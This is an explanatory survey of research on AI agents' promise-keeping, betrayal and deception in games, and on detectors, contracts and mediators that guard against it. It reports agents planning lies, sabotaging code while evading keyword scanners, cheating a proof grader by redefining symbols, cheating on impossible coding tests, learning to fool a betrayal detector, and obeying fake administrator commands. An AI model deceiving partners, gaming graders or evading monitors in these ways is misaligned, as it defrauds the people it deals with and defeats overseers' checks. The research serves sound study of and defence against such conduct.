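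The researchers then had language models play the full game. When copies of the same model played together, the agents based on GPT-4 and Claude 2 did best, mostly by disarming. To find out whether they could protect this cooperation, Mukobi and colleagues replaced one or two of the GPT-4 agents with exploiters that worked in three stages:

1. The exploiter behaved like the other agents until they had ten or fewer units left between them, or three years had passed.
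2. It then switched to a program trained to conquer territory in ordinary Diplomacy.
3. Once it had captured more than ten centres, or two years remained, it disarmed and collected points.

A single exploiter could profit from this strategy. Adding a second reduced the measured gain, because the two had to share what they captured. The victims often failed to defend themselves or organise a joint response, and some kept disarming while a neighbour was clearly preparing to attack. Mukobi and colleagues describe them as "extremely dovish and credulous", because they still believed the exploiters wanted peace long after the attacks had begun.

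The size of the exploiter's gain is uncertain, because the researchers ran only one game for each choice of exploiting players. The agents' failure to respond is more informative, because they had enough warning to retaliate and could communicate with each other, but used neither advantage. The exploiters' skill came from the specialised conquest program. Mukobi and colleagues had first tried asking language models to exploit the others, which worked much less well.

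### Newer language models

By 2025, general-purpose language models could play and negotiate in ordinary Diplomacy without special training. Every, a media company, reported that in public games that year, OpenAI's o3 schemed against and manipulated other models, while Anthropic's Claude often preferred peace to victory. The developers wrote in a launch post on Product Hunt's *AI Diplomacy* page that Claude 4 Opus refused to betray anyone even when it was losing. These accounts are brief and promotional, but they suggest that models of similar ability can behave very differently.

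*Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) measured how often four other models broke their promises. Each model played France in eight games. One copy of GPT-4o identified the promises the model made, and another checked whether its next moves kept them. Gemini 2.5 Flash broke the smallest share of its promises, 35.2% on average, and Kimi K2 broke the largest, 51.2%. The table shows the share of each kind of promise that the models broke.

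| | Not to attack | Not to interfere | To attack together | To support a unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18.9% | 10.4% | 59.8% | 65.8% |
| Qwen3 | 34.1% | 25.3% | 62.3% | 74.4% |
| Mistral Small | 28.7% | 23.2% | 78.1% | 76.0% |
| Kimi K2 | 49.3% | 29.9% | 61.6% | 71.8% |

Duffy and colleagues suggest that the models deliberately broke the promises that most limited their freedom. But some of the difference may come from mistakes. A model can keep a promise not to attack by doing nothing, whereas supporting another player's unit requires exactly the right order. In the main benchmark, between 6% and 14% of models' orders were invalid, and the judges counted a failure to act as a broken promise. The judges also agreed on only 84% of messages in a small reliability check. So the table probably overstates deliberate betrayal, especially in its last two columns.

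These percentages also can't be compared with Cicero's 0.76%, because Wongkamjan and colleagues divided the number of broken commitments by the number of all messages, most of which contained no promise. Developers have since released much stronger models, which should make fewer invalid moves but may be better at choosing when to betray.

Some of the 2025 models remained easy to deceive. In another test, Duffy and colleagues set up a game in which six players, all controlled by Mistral Small, regarded Turkey as an enemy. They told the model playing Turkey to win the others over within one round of negotiations. Lies and sincere apologies worked better than appeals to reason, fairness or empathy. Fake administrator commands to obey Turkey had the largest effect, and Duffy and colleagues report that they succeeded 31% of the time. A deceiver that can gain influence this way does not need to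 keep its contracts for eighty turns first.

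## How language-model agents keep and break promises

The judges in the Diplomacy experiments could see that a model had broken a promise, but not whether it had meant to. To separate planned deceit from a change of mind, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, had agents write down their intentions before promising anything. Five agents played ten rounds of a game, and each round had four steps:

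1. Each agent privately wrote down the action it intended to take and what it would tell the others.
2. The agents announced their actions in turn, each seeing the announcements made before its own. Nothing bound them to what they announced.
3. Each agent saw all the announcements and chose its actual action.
4. The agents learned what everyone had done and earned. Each then rated its trust in the others from 1 to 5, and saw its ratings again when planning the next round.

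An agent breaks a promise if it acts differently from what it announced. Shi and colleagues call the break premeditated if the agent's private plan also differed from the announcement. If the plan matched the announcement, the agent departed from its plan later.

Researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick in six games. All five agents ran on the same model in 18 conditions and on a mix of models in another 108. The agents made about 126,000 decisions over 20 trials of each condition.

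The most revealing game was the Diner's Dilemma, a five-player Prisoner's Dilemma in which diners split a bill equally and ordering the cheap meal counts as cooperation. An expensive meal costs $8 and is worth $10 to the diner who orders it, while a cheap one costs $2 and is worth $5. Each diner comes out $3 ahead if everyone orders the cheap meal, but only $2 ahead if everyone orders the expensive one. However, a diner who switches from the cheap meal to the expensive one gets $5 more enjoyment and pays only $1.20 more, because the other four cover the rest of the added cost.

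The table shows how often agents broke their word when all five ran on the same model.

| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma | 96.7% | 26.7% | 98.4% |
| El Farol Bar: going out pays only if fewer than half go | 49.3% | 36.6% | 98.6% |
| Fishing: the lake collapses if the total catch is too large | 74.2% | 53.8% | 10.2% |
| Volunteer's Dilemma: everyone loses unless someone gives up a small gain | 29.2% | 61.9% | 65.7% |
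| Public goods: shared contributions grow by half | 25.5% | 19.8% | 87.6% |
| Weakest link: the lowest effort sets everyone's reward | 15.3% | 0.0% | 25.0% |

No model was consistently honest or dishonest. Claude kept its word in every round of the weakest-link game but broke it in most rounds of the Volunteer's Dilemma. Agents had privately planned about 79% of their broken promises across all 18 conditions, and over 90% in the four conditions with the most broken promises. The clearest exception was GPT-5.2 in the Volunteer's Dilemma, which had planned only 4.5% of its broken promises. When it broke a promise, it had usually announced what it intended to do and then did something else.

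### Honest defectors

Some agents became more honest as they played. Claude broke every promise in the first round of the Diner's Dilemma, 6% in the second, and between 12% and 28% after that. In the public goods game, GPT-5.2 and Claude both broke nearly all their promises at the start and fewer than 10% by the end. Other rates hardly changed. GPT-5.2 broke at least 90% of its promises throughout the Diner's Dilemma. In the Volunteer's Dilemma it became less honest, and its rate of broken promises rose from 10% to 38% by the sixth round and ended at 33%.

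But agents that kept their word more often did not necessarily cooperate more. The Claude agents earned almost exactly $2 each in every round of the Diner's Dilemma, so they must have ordered expensive meals throughout. They kept their word more often only because they stopped announcing cheap meals. In the public goods game, the GPT-5.2 agents' earnings imply that they were contributing almost nothing by the last round, and they were mostly open about it. The Claude agents did become more cooperative in that game, raising their average contribution from nothing to about two of their five tokens.

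GPT-5.2's false announcements in the Diner's Dilemma probably deceived nobody for long. Its agents rated their trust in each other at 1.17 out of 5 on average and all ordered the expensive meal every time, so they seem to have expected each other to lie.

### Broken promises that are not betrayals

Llama agents broke their promises in the Diner's Dilemma even more often than GPT-5.2 agents, but in the opposite direction. They announced that they would order the expensive meal and then ordered the cheap one. They averaged $2.99 per round, close to the most that five cooperating diners can earn, but gave each other an average trust rating of 1.07, the lowest in any of the 18 conditions. A trust model that counted kept promises would rank these cooperators below a group of Claude agents that openly defected.

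Who gains from a broken promise therefore matters as much as how often promises are broken. In a companion study, *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) classified broken promises by who gained from them. They tested nine models on single rounds of the same six games, in groups of three to five. The researchers told each model what it and the others had supposedly announced, then asked what it would do. They supplied the announcements, rather than letting the models write their own, so that every model faced identical situations.

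The models broke their word in 56.6% of cases on average, from 29% for Qwen3-30B to 68% for Gemini 3 Flash. Some of these broken promises helped everyone. Suppose three fishermen share a lake that collapses if they catch more than nine fish. One says he will catch two, and the others say four each. If all three keep their word, they catch ten fish, the lake collapses and nobody gets anything. If the first fisherman catches only one, he keeps that fish and the others keep their four each.

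Models broke their promises 73% of the time when doing so would benefit them without harming the group, and 38% of the time when they could benefit only at the group's expense. The 38% is an average, and GPT-5 was far more selfish in the Diner's Dilemma, where it always ordered the expensive meal, whether it had promised to order that or the cheap one.

Another language model then read the reasoning behind the 20,428 broken promises. In about half of them, the reasoning never mentioned the announcement. The rate was 83% for GPT-5-mini and 19% for Qwen3-235B. The models described their choice as a lie or a broken promise, or reasoned about what the other players could see or might do, in only about one case in six. Shi and colleagues conclude that most of these models were pursuing the best payoff without reflecting on the promise.

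This need not contradict the high rates of premeditation in the repeated games, because the agents had different tasks in the two experiments. In the repeated games, an agent had to decide both what to announce and what to do, so its plan had to mention both. In the single rounds, it was assigned a promise instead of making its own. Shi and colleagues argue that a model willing to break an assigned promise would probably break its own too, but a model may give less weight to words it did not choose.

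Agents can also break promises for reasons that aren't selfish. *Empty Commitments* (2026) examines promises that an agent cannot keep because it lacks the means. For example, a supplier's agent might promise to send a tracking number tomorrow, although it will stop running when the conversation ends and nothing will start it again. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) placed models in a simulated workplace where several people could give them instructions. Smaller models kept promises even after the person concerned had released them. Larger models, and those that reason before answering, dropped a promise when anyone directly told them to, even if they had made it to someone else. A rival might therefore get a supplier's agent to abandon a buyer's order just by telling it to. Giving the models a rule about who could release a promise stopped them from deferring to the wrong people.

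### When models read announcements differently

A partner can also lose money because its model uses announcements differently from the other agents' model. When Shi and colleagues put one Llama agent with four GPT-5.2 agents in the Diner's Dilemma, the Llama agent averaged $0.82 per round and the others $2.37. With four Claude agents, the Llama agent averaged $0.02 and the others $2.62. A single Claude agent among four Llama agents averaged $5.99, close to the maximum of $6.80. These gaps appeared in the first round and lasted all ten.

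Shi and colleagues think the models interpret announcements in incompatible ways. On their account, Llama treats an announcement as a commitment and orders a cheap meal when the others say they will, while GPT-5.2 and Claude treat announcements as cheap talk, the economists' term for messages that cost nothing to send and bind nobody. If all five agents announce cheap meals and only the Llama agent orders one, it loses $1.80 while each of the others gains $3.20.

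An agent can exploit another in this way without targeting it. GPT-5.2's agents planned their false announcements, but they made the same announcements to other copies of GPT-5.2, which were not fooled. Two companies could each test their own agent with copies of itself, see nothing alarming, and discover the problem only when the two agents interacted.

The detailed results fit this explanation only partly. When playing with a Llama agent that announced first, the GPT-5.2 agents broke 79% of their announcements, but the Claude agents broke only 14%. The payoffs show that the Claude agents ordered expensive meals throughout, so they must usually have announced this in advance. Yet the Llama agent playing with them still ordered cheap meals in about half the rounds, compared with about 31% when it played with the less honest GPT-5.2 agents. Agents in the all-Llama groups also ordered cheap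 meals after hearing the others announce expensive ones. Llama may therefore have been bad at protecting itself whatever the others announced, in which case agreeing on what announcements mean would not help it much.

Letting the Llama agent announce last did not help it either. Its average fell from $0.82 to $0.23 with GPT-5.2, and from $0.02 to −$0.10 with Claude. Shi and colleagues suggest that hearing more announcements only misled it more. But every agent saw all the announcements before choosing a meal, so announcing last changed only what the Llama agent knew when it announced.

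Groups that mixed only GPT-5.2 and Claude had no such gap, because all the agents ordered expensive meals and earned $2 each. Shi and colleagues report that both models learned to announce these orders truthfully by the fourth round, and that trust then rose from about 1.3 to 4 out of 5 as the agents learned to predict each other's defection. This seems to have happened mainly in groups with a Claude majority, since four GPT-5.2 agents playing with one Claude agent still broke at least two-thirds of their announcements.

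An agent can earn more than others without exploiting them. In the El Farol game, Llama agents nearly always announced that they would go to the bar and then stayed home, which earned them nothing. A single Claude agent in the group went to the bar most of the time and averaged $7.40. It profited from ignoring their announcements but did not reduce their payoffs.

### Searching for betrayal and sabotage

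Standard games give agents few chances to build trust and then abuse it. *Fig* (Gu, Wang and Ouporov, 2026) automates the search for situations that bring out such behaviour. Its system takes a description of a behaviour, such as betrayal, and finds or invents games where an agent might benefit from it. The system then changes the rules, opponents or instructions to create an opportunity for that behaviour. In one invented game, the keeper of an archive can promise to share it in return for help that disadvantages the helper, then refuse after getting the help.

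The five newer models tested were DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-5.6 Sol, Qwen3.8 Max Prime and Grok 4.7. The prompt told each model to play to win. The system produced 204 usable scenarios covering six behaviours, and each model played each scenario three times. Another language model judged the results using automatic checks on the game state.

| | Betrayal | Sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | 38 | 33 |
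| Episodes in which the model attempted it | 49.7% | 43.1% |
| Scenarios in which at least one model attempted it | 82% | 73% |
| Change in attempts compared with the unmodified game, in percentage points | +9.4 | +16.0 |
| 95% confidence interval for that change | −15.2 to +31.9 | +2.0 to +32.0 |

The system looked for games that would tempt the models, so these rates do not show how often the models would betray a partner in ordinary use. The betrayal rates also do not show that the modifications worked, because Gu and colleagues could compare only eight of the betrayal scenarios with an unmodified game, and the difference could easily be chance. The models varied widely, with GPT-5.6 Sol attempting betrayal 35 percentage points more often than DeepSeek V4 Pro.

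Gu and colleagues left Claude models out of these results because the models refused to take part. But they also describe a separate trading game in which a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, had a partner that proposed a two-stage exchange and handed over its goods first. Haiku could have betrayed its partner by keeping the goods, but it wrote "I should honor this commitment" and completed its side.

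Reviewers also found that some apparent betrayals or acts of coordination came from misunderstandings. In one invented game, a model misread the display and concluded that an ally had defected, when in fact another player had moved into the same space.

Tekofsky's *Can Agents Fool Each Other?* describes a less formal test in the AI Village, a project where AI agents work together with their own computers and a group chat. Twelve agents had to build a role-playing game. Each morning every agent secretly rolled a die, and any that rolled a one became a saboteur for the day. Saboteurs tried to slip references to eggs into the game without being noticed. The agents could call up to four meetings a day to vote out a suspect.

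Two models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, got an egg past the others, both after failing at first. The agents had built programs to scan new code for words related to eggs, so Opus 4.6 hid an egg in a visual shape. The group caught four other models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, which had announced its sabotage plan in the group chat. Claude Sonnet 4.6 at first refused to sabotage the game, partly because it might lose its place in building it, but took part when it drew the saboteur role again.

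The agents were also too quick to suspect sabotage. GPT-5 had technical problems on the first day and said little, which made the others suspicious. DeepSeek-V3.2 then claimed to have found the word "egg" in the blank spaces of a script GPT-5 had written. The vote against GPT-5 was unanimous, and it apologised, although it had never been a saboteur. Tekofsky notes that clumsy work by weaker models often looked like sabotage to stronger ones. The game shows what some models could do when told to deceive, but it can't show how often models would choose to deceive, because dice assigned the saboteur role and gave the models unequal chances to play it.

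### Reading intent into behaviour

The written plans in the repeated games may be weaker evidence of intent than they seem, because the experiment may have encouraged agents to plan lies and carry them out. The prompts told agents to maximise their own outcome and asked separately what they would do and what they would announce. Each agent also saw its private plan again before acting, so it might have followed a planned lie partly because the plan was in front of it. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the plans may not reflect what produced the action.

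Explanations written alongside an action can be just as unreliable. In one example from the single-round study, Qwen3-30B explained at length why it should keep its promise to catch no fish, but its recorded action was to catch five. The researchers recorded the most common choice from five attempts, so the explanation may have come from an attempt in which the model chose differently. Some companies also filter their models' reasoning before researchers see it, so a model may have considered a promise that the visible reasoning doesn't mention.

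Another problem is that all six games, like the Prisoner's Dilemma, are classics that probably appeared in the models' training data. The rules given to the agents even named the El Farol Bar. A model might announce a cheap meal and order an expensive one because its training data describes players doing this, and it might behave differently in a real negotiation.

The Cooperative AI Foundation says that weak strategic ability can look like cooperation and give false reassurance. Llama's choice of cheap meals may be an example. Five Llama agents earned more together than five copies of GPT-5.2 or Claude, but a Llama agent surrounded by defectors kept ordering cheap meals, losing $3.80 each time. A more capable model with the same instructions might stop cooperating as soon as it understood the payoffs.

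Weak ability can look like betrayal too. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) had pairs of small open models play four two-player games for ten rounds. Without communication, the agents switched between cooperating and defecting in 64% of rounds. More than 90% of Qwen 2.5 agents switched every time, even in a game where cooperating always gave a higher payoff. Someone who saw one of these agents cooperate and then defect could easily mistake the change for betrayal.

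When the agents exchanged a one-sentence message before each round, switching fell to 19%, and cooperation rose by 18 to 23 percentage points depending on the game. So non-binding messages can make some models more dependable. Lorè and colleagues did not tell the agents what the games were called, which made the agents less likely to recognize them, but the payoffs were the familiar 5, 3, 1 and 0. The effect varied widely between models, and in five of the 96 combinations of model, game and story, the messages made play less steady.

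OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all released stronger models since these experiments on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick. The models in the single-round study and the AI Village game are also out of date, and OpenAI has already followed the newer GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6. The rates for particular models are therefore a poor guide to how their successors will behave, especially where a model cooperated because it had not worked out how to gain by defecting.

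## Detecting a defector before it strikes

Tests of a model show how copies of it have behaved, but a buyer about to send $100,000 needs to know what this supplier plans to do. If a defector acts exactly as an honest agent would until it strikes, the buyer has nothing to detect. But defectors may not imitate honest agents perfectly. They might write differently or make suspicious offers, and other agents may have seen them do something that the buyer didn't see.

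### Behaviour and language

*A Cooperative Reinforcement Learning Environment for Detecting and Penalizing Betrayal* (Pittaras, 2022) describes a game in which two agents, Alice and Bob, search for food. Each searches its own small area but can see only the other's, so each relies on the other's directions. Alice can gain by misdirecting Bob, because food that Bob misses may turn up in Alice's area in the next round. But hunger garbles an agent's messages, so if Bob starves, Alice loses reliable directions. Pittaras programmed Bob to tell the truth and trained Alice by trial and error. Alice learned to lie and earned more than Bob.

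Pittaras then trained a neural network to tell which of Alice's messages were lies, using 33 features such as hunger, past rewards and the messages themselves. It scored 68% on macro F1, a measure that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. Random guessing scored 49%.

This classifier would not have warned Bob in advance, because it identifies lies only as Alice tells them. It also learned from thousands of Alice's turns that Pittaras had labelled, whereas the components buyer has no examples of its supplier cheating. When Pittaras used the classifier to penalize betrayal during training, agents apparently learned to fool it, and their betrayal scores fell almost to zero. Training agents against a detector can therefore make defectors harder to detect.

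People sometimes reveal a coming betrayal in what they write. *Linguistic Harbingers of Betrayal* (Niculae, Kumar and colleagues, 2015) studied messages from 249 online games of Diplomacy between people. It matched each friendship that ended in betrayal with a similar one that lasted, and used only messages from before the last friendly act. Future betrayers were more positive and polite than their victims, and wrote less about future plans. A model that used such cues from one season of messages correctly predicted whether the friendship would end in betrayal 57% of the time, compared with 52% by chance.

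Predicting when the betrayal would happen was also difficult. Shortly before it, betrayers became even more positive but less polite, while victims became more polite and made more requests. A model trained to pick out the final season before a betrayal had an F1 score of 0.31. Flagging every season would have scored about 0.25, since 14% of seasons were final ones. Of the model's false alarms, 39% were near misses that came within two seasons of the last friendly act.

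Niculae and colleagues point out that the human victims missed these signs, but their data could hardly have shown otherwise, because a player who foresaw a betrayal and attacked first would not have counted as a victim. The cues may not work on AI agents, since a language model can keep its tone steady if instructed to. Models' visible reasoning is also becoming less reliable as evidence of their plans.

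### Offers that reward betrayal

A buyer can also examine what would happen if it accepted an offer and the other side broke its word. *Should I Trust You?* (Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents CTRL-D, a detector that does this for Diplomacy. It turns a message into a set of proposed moves, then uses part of Cicero to estimate how each player would fare if they followed the proposal or did something else. From these estimates it calculates three quantities: bait, switch and edge. The table applies them to the components buyer, using the textbook payoffs and ignoring later trade.

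| | What it measures | $2,000 order | $100,000 order |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bait** | What the buyer gains by accepting if the supplier keeps its word | 2 | 100 |
| **Switch** | What the buyer loses if it accepts and the supplier then breaks its word | 3 | 150 |
| **Edge** | What a supplier that intends to cheat gains if the buyer accepts | 4 | 200 |

CTRL-D combines these numbers with the wording of the message. Wongkamjan and colleagues trained it on games in which players had marked their own lies, then tested it on 1,000 other messages, 80 of which were lies. It flagged 20 messages, and 19 of them were lies (95% precision), but it missed the other 61 lies (24% recall). A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, caught 55% of the lies but flagged almost half of all messages, and fewer than one in ten of its flags were correct.

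Most of the lies that CTRL-D missed contained no proposal for it to analyse, because players can also lie by making false excuses or pretending to be loyal. In a much larger collection of games, some of them involving Cicero, CTRL-D's precision was 73%. Players had not marked their lies in those games, so reviewers checked the flagged messages against the senders' final moves, and the recall is unknown.

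Unlike Pittaras's classifier, this kind of analysis can warn a buyer before it pays. But an honest supplier and a concealed defector make the same offer, so the numbers in the table would be the same for both. The buyer can tell from them that the large order is risky, but not whether this supplier would cheat.

### Recognizing an unfamiliar opponent

An agent that reasons less deeply than its deceiver may still notice that something is wrong. Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2024) propose a method for this, ℵ-IPOMDP (pronounced "aleph-IPOMDP"), in *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection*. They tested it in a twelve-round ultimatum game, in which a sender makes offers and a receiver accepts or refuses them.

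The receiver knows about two kinds of sender. Some make random offers, so refusing them achieves nothing. Others want to keep a certain share but will offer more after a refusal. A sender that reasons one level deeper can exploit this by pretending to be random. It starts with a generous offer, which a self-interested sender would be unlikely to make, then offers much less. The receiver accepts the low offers because it still believes the sender is random, since a random sender is as likely to produce this sequence of offers as any other.

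Alon and colleagues add a check that doesn't require the receiver to understand the trick:

1. The receiver simulates many games against each kind of sender it knows about.
2. It checks whether the actual offers look typical of that kind. For example, it can compress the sequence of offers with gzip, a common file-compression program. A sequence that repeats the same low offer compresses much more than a typical random one.
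3. It checks whether its own total earnings fall within the range that the simulations produced.
4. If a kind of sender fails either check, the receiver rules it out permanently. Once it has ruled out every kind, it refuses all further offers.

Refusing everything hurts both players, but a sender that can predict this response has a reason not to provoke it. In one set of simulations, the method reduced the ratio of the sender's earnings to the receiver's by more than 40%.

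The sender could still deceive the receiver because it knew exactly how the checks worked. It varied its offers and gave enough to keep the receiver's earnings within the expected range for as long as that was profitable. The checks helped mainly by forcing the sender to give up more to deceive the receiver. Stricter checks limited deception further, but they also led the receiver to reject senders that really were random, which reduced its own earnings. No single level of strictness worked best against every sender.

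The components supplier would have passed both checks, because it delivered every small order and the buyer earned exactly what it expected. The deceptive sender in the ultimatum game took its profit gradually, so its behaviour became more suspicious over time, whereas the supplier needed to behave dishonestly only once. Alon and colleagues acknowledge that their method should also guard against last-minute betrayal.

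### Reports from other agents

Agents sometimes report each other. In *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them* (2026), Constantin describes an experiment in which Google DeepMind asked 100 Gemini agents to prove 71 mathematical conjectures without cheating. Every proof that passed the automatic grader went into a shared library. About an hour in, one agent found that it could make a conjecture trivially true by redefining its symbols. Others learned the trick from the library, and within 27 minutes the agents had gone through the whole problem set. In all, 14% of the agents cheated, while about a quarter checked others' work, boycotted cheats or filed complaints.

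Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026), in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, tested how readily agents report a teammate. They gave teams of three agents coding tasks that were impossible to pass without cheating, because one test contradicted the instructions. In 140 teams, a fourth agent, which the researchers controlled, announced that it had cheated to pass. About 30% of the other agents mentioned this in their final reports to the user. The rates were 87% to 97% for two Claude models and 0% to 20% for the other five models. Telling agents that a human auditor would review the team's chat made no clear difference.

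The announcement also made some agents more likely to cheat. DeepSeek V4 Pro agents cheated 98% of the time after reading it, compared with 78% when the fourth agent stayed silent. Hardly any agents criticized the cheat in the chat, so most warnings reached the user but not the other agents.

These cheats were trying to fool a grader, whereas the components supplier betrayed a partner by deceiving its own customer. Other agents could also already see the evidence, either in the shared library or in the cheat's own announcement. A concealed defector that has not yet cheated anyone leaves no such evidence, although other agents might know its plans if it has accomplices.

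Rewards could encourage more agents to report what they know. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) suggests paying a bounty to agents that flag suspicious behaviour, provided an overseer verifies the report. *Breaking the Secret* (2026) proposes discouraging false accusations by requiring a deposit from the accuser, which it loses if the report proves invalid. Both proposals address collusion. With a planned betrayal, however, a deposit could also discourage true warnings, because an overseer may find nothing to verify before the strike. A defector that learned of the accusation could deliver the next order as agreed, and the accuser would lose its deposit.

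### When most alarms are false

Even an accurate detector will mostly accuse honest agents if defectors are rare. Suppose that 1% of suppliers are concealed defectors, and that a detector flags 90% of them and 5% of honest suppliers. Among 10,000 suppliers, the results would be:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Concealed defectors | 90 | 10 |
| Honest suppliers | 495 | 9,405 |

Only 90 of the 585 flagged suppliers, or about 15%, are defectors. CTRL-D has a similar problem. It achieved 95% precision in a test where 8% of messages were lies, but if only 1% had been lies, the same error rates would have given a precision of about 69%. That estimate is uncertain because it depends on a single false alarm.

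A buyer that turned away every flagged supplier would be worse off overall. On the large order, refusing all 585 flagged suppliers would save it 50 points on each of the 90 defectors but lose it 100 on each of the 495 honest ones, so it would lose eleven times as many points as it saved. Refusal would be worthwhile only if the detector flagged fewer than about 0.45% of honest suppliers.

Repeated checks make an honest agent more likely to be falsely flagged at least once. If a detector checks an honest supplier at each of twenty orders, and each check has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the supplier has a 64% chance of being flagged at least once.

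False alarms can also give some otherwise honest suppliers a reason to cheat, by reducing the future trade they can expect. If a supplier with a discount factor of 0.98 has a 5% chance each round that a false alarm will end the relationship, its effective discount factor falls to 0.98 × 0.95, or about 0.93. It then gains by cheating on any order more than about 13.5 times the normal size, compared with 49 times if there were no false alarms.

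A false alarm can also damage relationships with other agents. If a buyer refuses a supplier because of one, agents that still trust the supplier may conclude that the buyer is the defector and refuse to deal with the buyer.

A detector that makes many mistakes can still be useful if the response to an alarm does little harm to honest agents. Wongkamjan and colleagues suggest using flags to make people pause and question an offer before accepting it. The components buyer could respond to a flag by splitting the batch into $2,000 orders. An honest supplier would wait longer for its money, but a defector could steal no more than $2,000.

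## Agreements that cannot be broken

Splitting the order protects the buyer without revealing anything about the supplier. A binding agreement can do the same for an order of any size. It changes what the supplier would gain by cheating, so the buyer has less need to know what the supplier intends.

### Payments that depend on conduct

Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Get It in Writing*, study contracts that move rewards between agents based on their actions. One agent proposes a contract, and any other agent can veto it. If they all accept, each agent can still choose any action, but the payments follow automatically.

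Suppose two players in the Prisoner's Dilemma sign a contract under which anyone who defects pays the other player f points. If both defect, the payments cancel out. Against a cooperator, defecting now earns 5 − f and cooperating earns 3, so defection stops paying once f is above 2. Against a defector, cooperating earns f and defecting earns 1, so cooperation is better once f is above 1. A penalty above 2 therefore makes cooperation the better choice whatever the other player does. With f = 2.5, the payoffs are:

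| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 3 for you, 3 for the other | 2.5 for you, 2.5 for the other |
| **You defect** | 2.5 for you, 2.5 for the other | 1 for you, 1 for the other |

Selfish players have a reason to sign, because they would earn 1 each without the contract and earn 3 each with it.

The components buyer could use the same idea. On the $100,000 order, the supplier earns 150 points by delivering and 250 by keeping the money. If the contract requires a supplier that doesn't deliver to give the buyer 101 points, keeping the money earns only 149. The buyer would then have 101 points even after a betrayal, compared with 50 if it hadn't ordered, so it should place the order however likely it thinks a betrayal is.

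Christoffersen and colleagues prove a general version of this result for games with any number of agents and rounds, under strong assumptions. Every agent must see everything that happens, one fixed agent must make all the proposals, and contracts must be able to attach a large payment to any action in any situation. If each agent also acts in its own interest at every point in the game, and so never makes an empty threat, the agents always reach the highest possible total payoff.

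The proof relies on the proposer's self-interest. The proposer can choose the plan with the highest total payoff, set penalties that deter anyone from deviating from it, and offer each of the others just enough to make signing worthwhile. It keeps the rest, so it wants the largest possible total. This also makes the outcome unfair, because only the proposer gains from the contract. If several agents can make proposals, they may agree on a plan with less than the highest total.

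The researchers also trained selfish agents to use contracts in five games, in groups of two, four and eight. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents reached the best possible total at every group size, while agents that could only give each other voluntary gifts did much worse. Cleanup is a harder game in which agents eat apples that grow only if someone cleans a nearby river, and cleaning earns nothing. A contract in this game sets a payment for each piece of waste removed. Standard training worked poorly in the larger Cleanup groups, probably because agents had to choose contracts before they had learned how to act under them. Training them on random contracts before letting them propose and accept their own largely solved this problem.

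These agents had less to work out than real negotiators would. The researchers designed each contract's terms by hand and left only the size of the payment open. No agent could refuse to pay, because the software changed the rewards directly.

### Contracts between language models

Language models can negotiate their own agreements. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) had two copies of a model cross a board of coloured squares. Each move cost a chip of the square's colour, and one player started without blue chips and the other without red. In one version, players could make and break promises to pay for each other's later moves. In others, they negotiated a contract that computer code or a judge model enforced. Under the contracts that covered chips, a player that had run out of the chips it owed scored zero for the whole game.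 The researchers found that contracts could produce better joint results than ordinary trading.

Agents can break a contract that is not enforced. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) simulates a customer and a caterer who agree on a contract and then carry it out over several weeks, with changing prices, spoiled food and lost deliveries. Language-model agents broke contracts with cooperative partners in 16% to 90% of episodes, and did so about as often when the contracts were easy to fulfil. Instructions not to defect, or institutional incentives, cut the rate to between 2.8% and 13.1%, but the agents then earned considerably less.

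The agents also wrote poor contracts when conditions were unpredictable. In one such setting, only three of nine pairings of models agreed on terms that benefited both sides. The agents rarely specified what should happen if something went wrong unless prompted to. Enforcing contracts like these could hold an honest supplier to terms it cannot meet.

### Mediators

A mediator is a third party that acts for any agent that delegates to it, while the others act for themselves. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it can follow a public rule. If both players delegate, it cooperates for both, and if only one does, it defects for that player. The table shows what a player would earn with the textbook payoffs.

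| | The other cooperates | The other defects | The other delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| **You defect** | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| **You delegate** | 5 | 1 | 3 |

Delegating never earns less than defecting, and it earns more if the other player delegates too. A player can therefore delegate safely without trusting the other player, but it must trust the mediator.

In *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev (2023) trained a mediator by trial and error alongside selfish agents. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents cooperated less than 1% of the time without the mediator. When it was available, each agent let it choose their move about 96% of the time, and when both did, the mediator cooperated for them about 98% of the time.

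Larger groups are harder because an agent can stay out and benefit from the others' cooperation. Suppose three agents each decide whether to put 1 point into a pot, which doubles and is then split equally. If the mediator contributes for any two agents that delegate, the third gains 4/3 by staying out and only 1 by joining. Ivanov and colleagues therefore trained another mediator to discourage free-riding. When only two of the three agents delegate, it can contribute just three-quarters of the time, so that staying out also earns 1 on average. The table shows average rewards on a scale where 1 is the best possible.

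| | 3 agents | 10 agents | 25 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mediator | 0.012 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Mediator that only maximises its members' total | 0.652 | 0.005 | 0.014 |
| Mediator that also discourages free-riding | 0.891 | 0.827 | 0.817 |

Making agents delegate for longer also helped. In a repeated version of the game with three agents, the mediator that discouraged free-riding achieved 0.478 when agents could withdraw after every step, and 0.986 when they had to delegate for ten steps at a time.

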